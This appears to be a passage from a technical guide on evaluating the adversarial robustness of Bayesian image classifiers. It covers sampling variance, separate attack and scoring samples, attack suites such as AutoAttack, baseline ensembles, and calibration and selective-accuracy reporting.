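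Däubener and Fischer measured the accuracy of their variational network ten times on attacked Fashion-MNIST images. The accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.92 percentage points with one sample per prediction and 0.39 with a hundred. For an accuracy of 36.5%, the test-set standard error is 0.48 points with 10,000 images and 1.5 points with 1,000, so beyond a hundred samples per prediction, the limited size of the test set adds more uncertainty than the sampling does.

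Neither figure includes variation between training runs, which Feng and colleagues found to be large at small budgets. Suppose robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs and 0.4 points across redraws of the samples within one run. The standard deviation due to training alone is then $\sqrt{2.0^2-0.4^2}\approx1.96$ points. With HMC, an independent chain is the equivalent of a new run. If chains differ by more than their sampling noise, they haven't converged, and the evaluator should report that as a failure of inference.

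### Separate samples for attacking and scoring

If the system draws new weights for each query, the attacker can't know which networks will classify the image. The evaluator should therefore build the attack on one set of weight samples and score it on another. Scoring it on the same samples would make the classifier look weaker than it is, because the perturbation partly fits those networks.

Däubener and Fischer worked out the effect for classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. A perturbation changes the label only if its length exceeds

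$$r=\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the true label and a rival label, $g$ is the input gradient of that gap, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that closes the gap fastest. The scoring samples determine $m$ and $g$. With $m=1$ and $\|g\|=2$, a perfectly aligned perturbation needs a length of 0.5, and one that is 60° off needs a length of 1. Using more attack samples narrows the angle, and in their experiments it lowered accuracy for every model.

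The number of scoring samples mattered much less. The variational network's accuracy under attack was 35.8% with one scoring sample and 36.5% with 100. Fewer scoring samples widen the angle but also lengthen the gradient, and the two effects roughly cancel. A system therefore gains little protection from averaging only a few random networks per query.

Random draws also complicate the definition of a successful attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that one input can fool a randomised classifier on some draws and not on others. If the deployed system averages ten new samples per query, the evaluator should report each image's probability of error. If an image fools the system on 10% of queries, an attacker who can resubmit it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

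If the claim is about the exact posterior predictive, errors caused by random sampling shouldn't count as successful attacks. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies classifiers that transform their inputs at random, criticises evaluations that score attacks with only the 10 to 30 samples typically used to build them. The problem is worse if the code checks the label after every step and stops at the first error. With a 2% chance of a random error per check, 40 checks produce a false success 55% of the time. The remedy is to rescore the final image on a larger, fresh set of samples.

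If the system stores a fixed set of sampled networks, the attack and the scoring should both use that set, because new draws would test a different classifier. If the set has a hundred networks and using them all at every step takes too much computation, the attacker can use random subsets of ten and check the final image on all hundred. Checking on the full set gives the deployed label without sampling error, but conclusions about the posterior are still subject to it.

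Keeping the stored weights secret isn't a good substitute for testing against an attacker who has them. Carlini and colleagues allow fresh random values to be kept secret if the attacker knows their distribution, but they say a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A set of HMC samples that took weeks to compute doesn't meet the first requirement.

### The seven recommendations of Feng and colleagues

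Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the faults they found in earlier evaluations.

| Recommendation | Fault it can reveal or prevent |
|---|---|
| Attack the loss of the average prediction | An attack that raises the average loss without changing the deployed label |
| Remove any second softmax | Distorted losses and gradients from an attack library that expects logits |
| Fix the normalisation layers but leave dropout and other random components on | Leaked batch statistics, or an accidental test of a point-estimate network |
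| Monitor the gradients throughout the attack | Gradients that round to zero and leave the image unchanged |
| Increase the budget; if the classifier still resists, attack fixed networks from the posterior | Gradient masking |
| If PGD fails, use a stronger suite such as AutoAttack | Apparent robustness that depends on PGD's loss or step size |
| Design the attack for the whole pipeline | A weak rejection rule that attacks on the label leave untested |

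The programmer can avoid the effect of a second softmax by passing the logarithms of the averaged probabilities to the attack library as logits. The library's softmax then returns exactly the averaged probabilities. The true label's probability can still round to 1, but a targeted attack can avoid that problem by raising $\log\bar p_k$ for a wrong label $k$. If the code computes $\log\bar p_k$ directly from the sampled networks' log-probabilities, the logarithm's gradient stays usable even when $\bar p_k$ is too small to store.

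Increasing the perturbation budget is a useful check on an attack. Accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for only 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. If an attack leaves 60% of the images correctly classified at this budget, it is failing to find perturbations that would cause errors.

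Passing this check doesn't prove that the attack is strong at small budgets, because a large budget may let it escape a flat region where it would get stuck with a smaller budget. Attacking one fixed posterior sample helps explain why an attack fails. If the attack fails on that single network too, averaging can't be the only explanation. If it succeeds on single networks but not on their average, averaging may be giving real protection or only cancelling the gradients, and a gradient-free search can help tell which.

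Feng and colleagues chose the two-stage PGD+ attack for systems that decline uncertain inputs, after finding it stronger than both 80 steps of PGD aimed only at accuracy and an attack on a weighted combination of accuracy and uncertainty. But their dropout network on MNIST had lower selective accuracy under ordinary PGD than under PGD+, so an evaluator should run both.

### What a strong attack suite contains

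AutoAttack is still the usual starting point. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks, which run with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses untargeted cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong labels with a loss based on differences between logits. Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients.

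*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles of attacks that all look for the smallest damaging perturbation. The distances these attacks find give an estimate of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. The ensembles include random restarts and targeted runs, and an algorithm divides 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks, counting each forward or backward pass as one query.

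In tests of 30 defended classifiers, the rankings depended on the attack budget. Under the Euclidean norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget changed. On the 13 defences not used to design the ensembles, AutoAttack was still stronger at its standard maximum-norm budgets, by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Running both the ensembles and AutoAttack gives a full curve across budgets and a stronger check at the standard budget.

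Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they don't faithfully test defences that mask gradients. This gap is serious for Bayesian classifiers because masked gradients have been a problem in past evaluations of them. The evaluator should add a gradient-free search, such as Square Attack or the genetic algorithm that Yuan and colleagues used, and a transfer attack from an ordinary network. If either succeeds on many images that the white-box attack could not break, gradient masking is a likely cause. Carlini and colleagues found that the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did poorly on randomised models, so the evaluator should hold the posterior samples fixed during the search and then rescore the result on new samples.

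Averaging greatly increases the computation these suites need. With ten posterior samples, 12,000 queries require 120,000 network passes per image, and with a hundred samples, 1.2 million. To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest stopping if a classifier's curve after 4,000 queries lies below a baseline's full-budget curve, since extra queries can only lower it. This reasoning requires a fixed sample set, because with new draws, chance errors can also lower the curve.

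The evaluator should combine the attacks image by image. If two attacks each leave 40% of images correctly classified, but no image is correctly classified under both, robust accuracy against the pair is 0%. Reporting the result of either attack alone would give 40%.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a test of the attack itself. The evaluator makes a deliberately vulnerable version of the classifier, runs the original attack on it, and compares the result with random guessing that uses about as many queries. An attack that succeeds on 95% of images when random guessing succeeds on 5% has passed a meaningful test, but if both succeed on 95%, the test was too easy. The modified classifier should produce its output the same way as the original, which for a Bayesian network includes averaging over posterior samples.

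### Baselines that isolate the posterior

Feng and colleagues compared their Bayesian networks only with point-estimate networks. That comparison tests whether a Bayesian classifier is more robust than an ordinary one, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the training method, from averaging in general, or from the posterior.

A network at the posterior mean weights helps separate the effect of training from that of averaging, because it comes from the same training run as the Bayesian classifier. Suppose robust accuracy at a small budget is 20% for the point-estimate network, 28% for the mean-weight network and 30% for the Bayesian average. Eight points of the ten-point gain then come from the training procedure. This baseline suits mean-field variational inference. For HMC, single posterior samples are better because the mean weights may not form a sensible network.

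A deep ensemble shows how much any average of trained networks would achieve. If an ensemble with one member per sample of the Bayesian classifier also reaches 31% in this example, there is no reason to credit the posterior for that result. Such an ensemble uses the same compute as the classifier for prediction, but not always for training. A hundred ensemble members need a hundred training runs, while a hundred dropout samples need only one. The evaluator should therefore include a second ensemble that matches the classifier's training compute, even if it has only a few members.

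All the baselines need the same training images, augmentation and tuning effort, as well as the same attack steps and restarts. The attack on each ensemble should follow the gradient of its averaged prediction.

### Measures to report together

Log-likelihood measures the quality of the probabilities, but its average can hide rare, extreme errors. If a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on 99 images and $10^{-10}$ on one, its mean negative log-likelihood is 0.24. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.79 on every image has almost the same mean but classifies them all correctly.

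The evaluator should report log-likelihood as well as calibration error, because a useless classifier can have zero calibration error. For example, always predicting 10% for every class gives perfect calibration on a balanced ten-class test set. The evaluator should report both measures separately for clean and attacked images, because good calibration on clean images doesn't imply good calibration under attack.

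An evaluation should plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, from zero to the point where the attack makes the classifier mislabel every image or reduces its accuracy to chance. The area under that curve doesn't show whether the classifier is robust to small perturbations or large ones. The curve also doesn't measure confidence, so it can't distinguish a classifier that is barely wrong from one that is certain of the wrong label.

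Selective accuracy fills part of that gap, but networks with nearly the same selective accuracy can differ greatly in confidence. On clean MNIST images, all four of Feng and colleagues' Bayesian convolutional networks had an average selective accuracy of at least 99.98%. On the images they answered, the average loss was 0.20 for HMC, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.82 for the true label. For the others it was no more than 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.98.

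An average over all rejection rates also does not show how the system performs at the threshold it will use. The evaluator can set that threshold on clean validation data, then report the share of clean test images the system rejects and the share of misclassified attacked images it accepts. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off across thresholds.

They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested published defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. For a Bayesian classifier with stored samples, the release should include every set of weights used for scoring, because a new sampling run would produce a different classifier.
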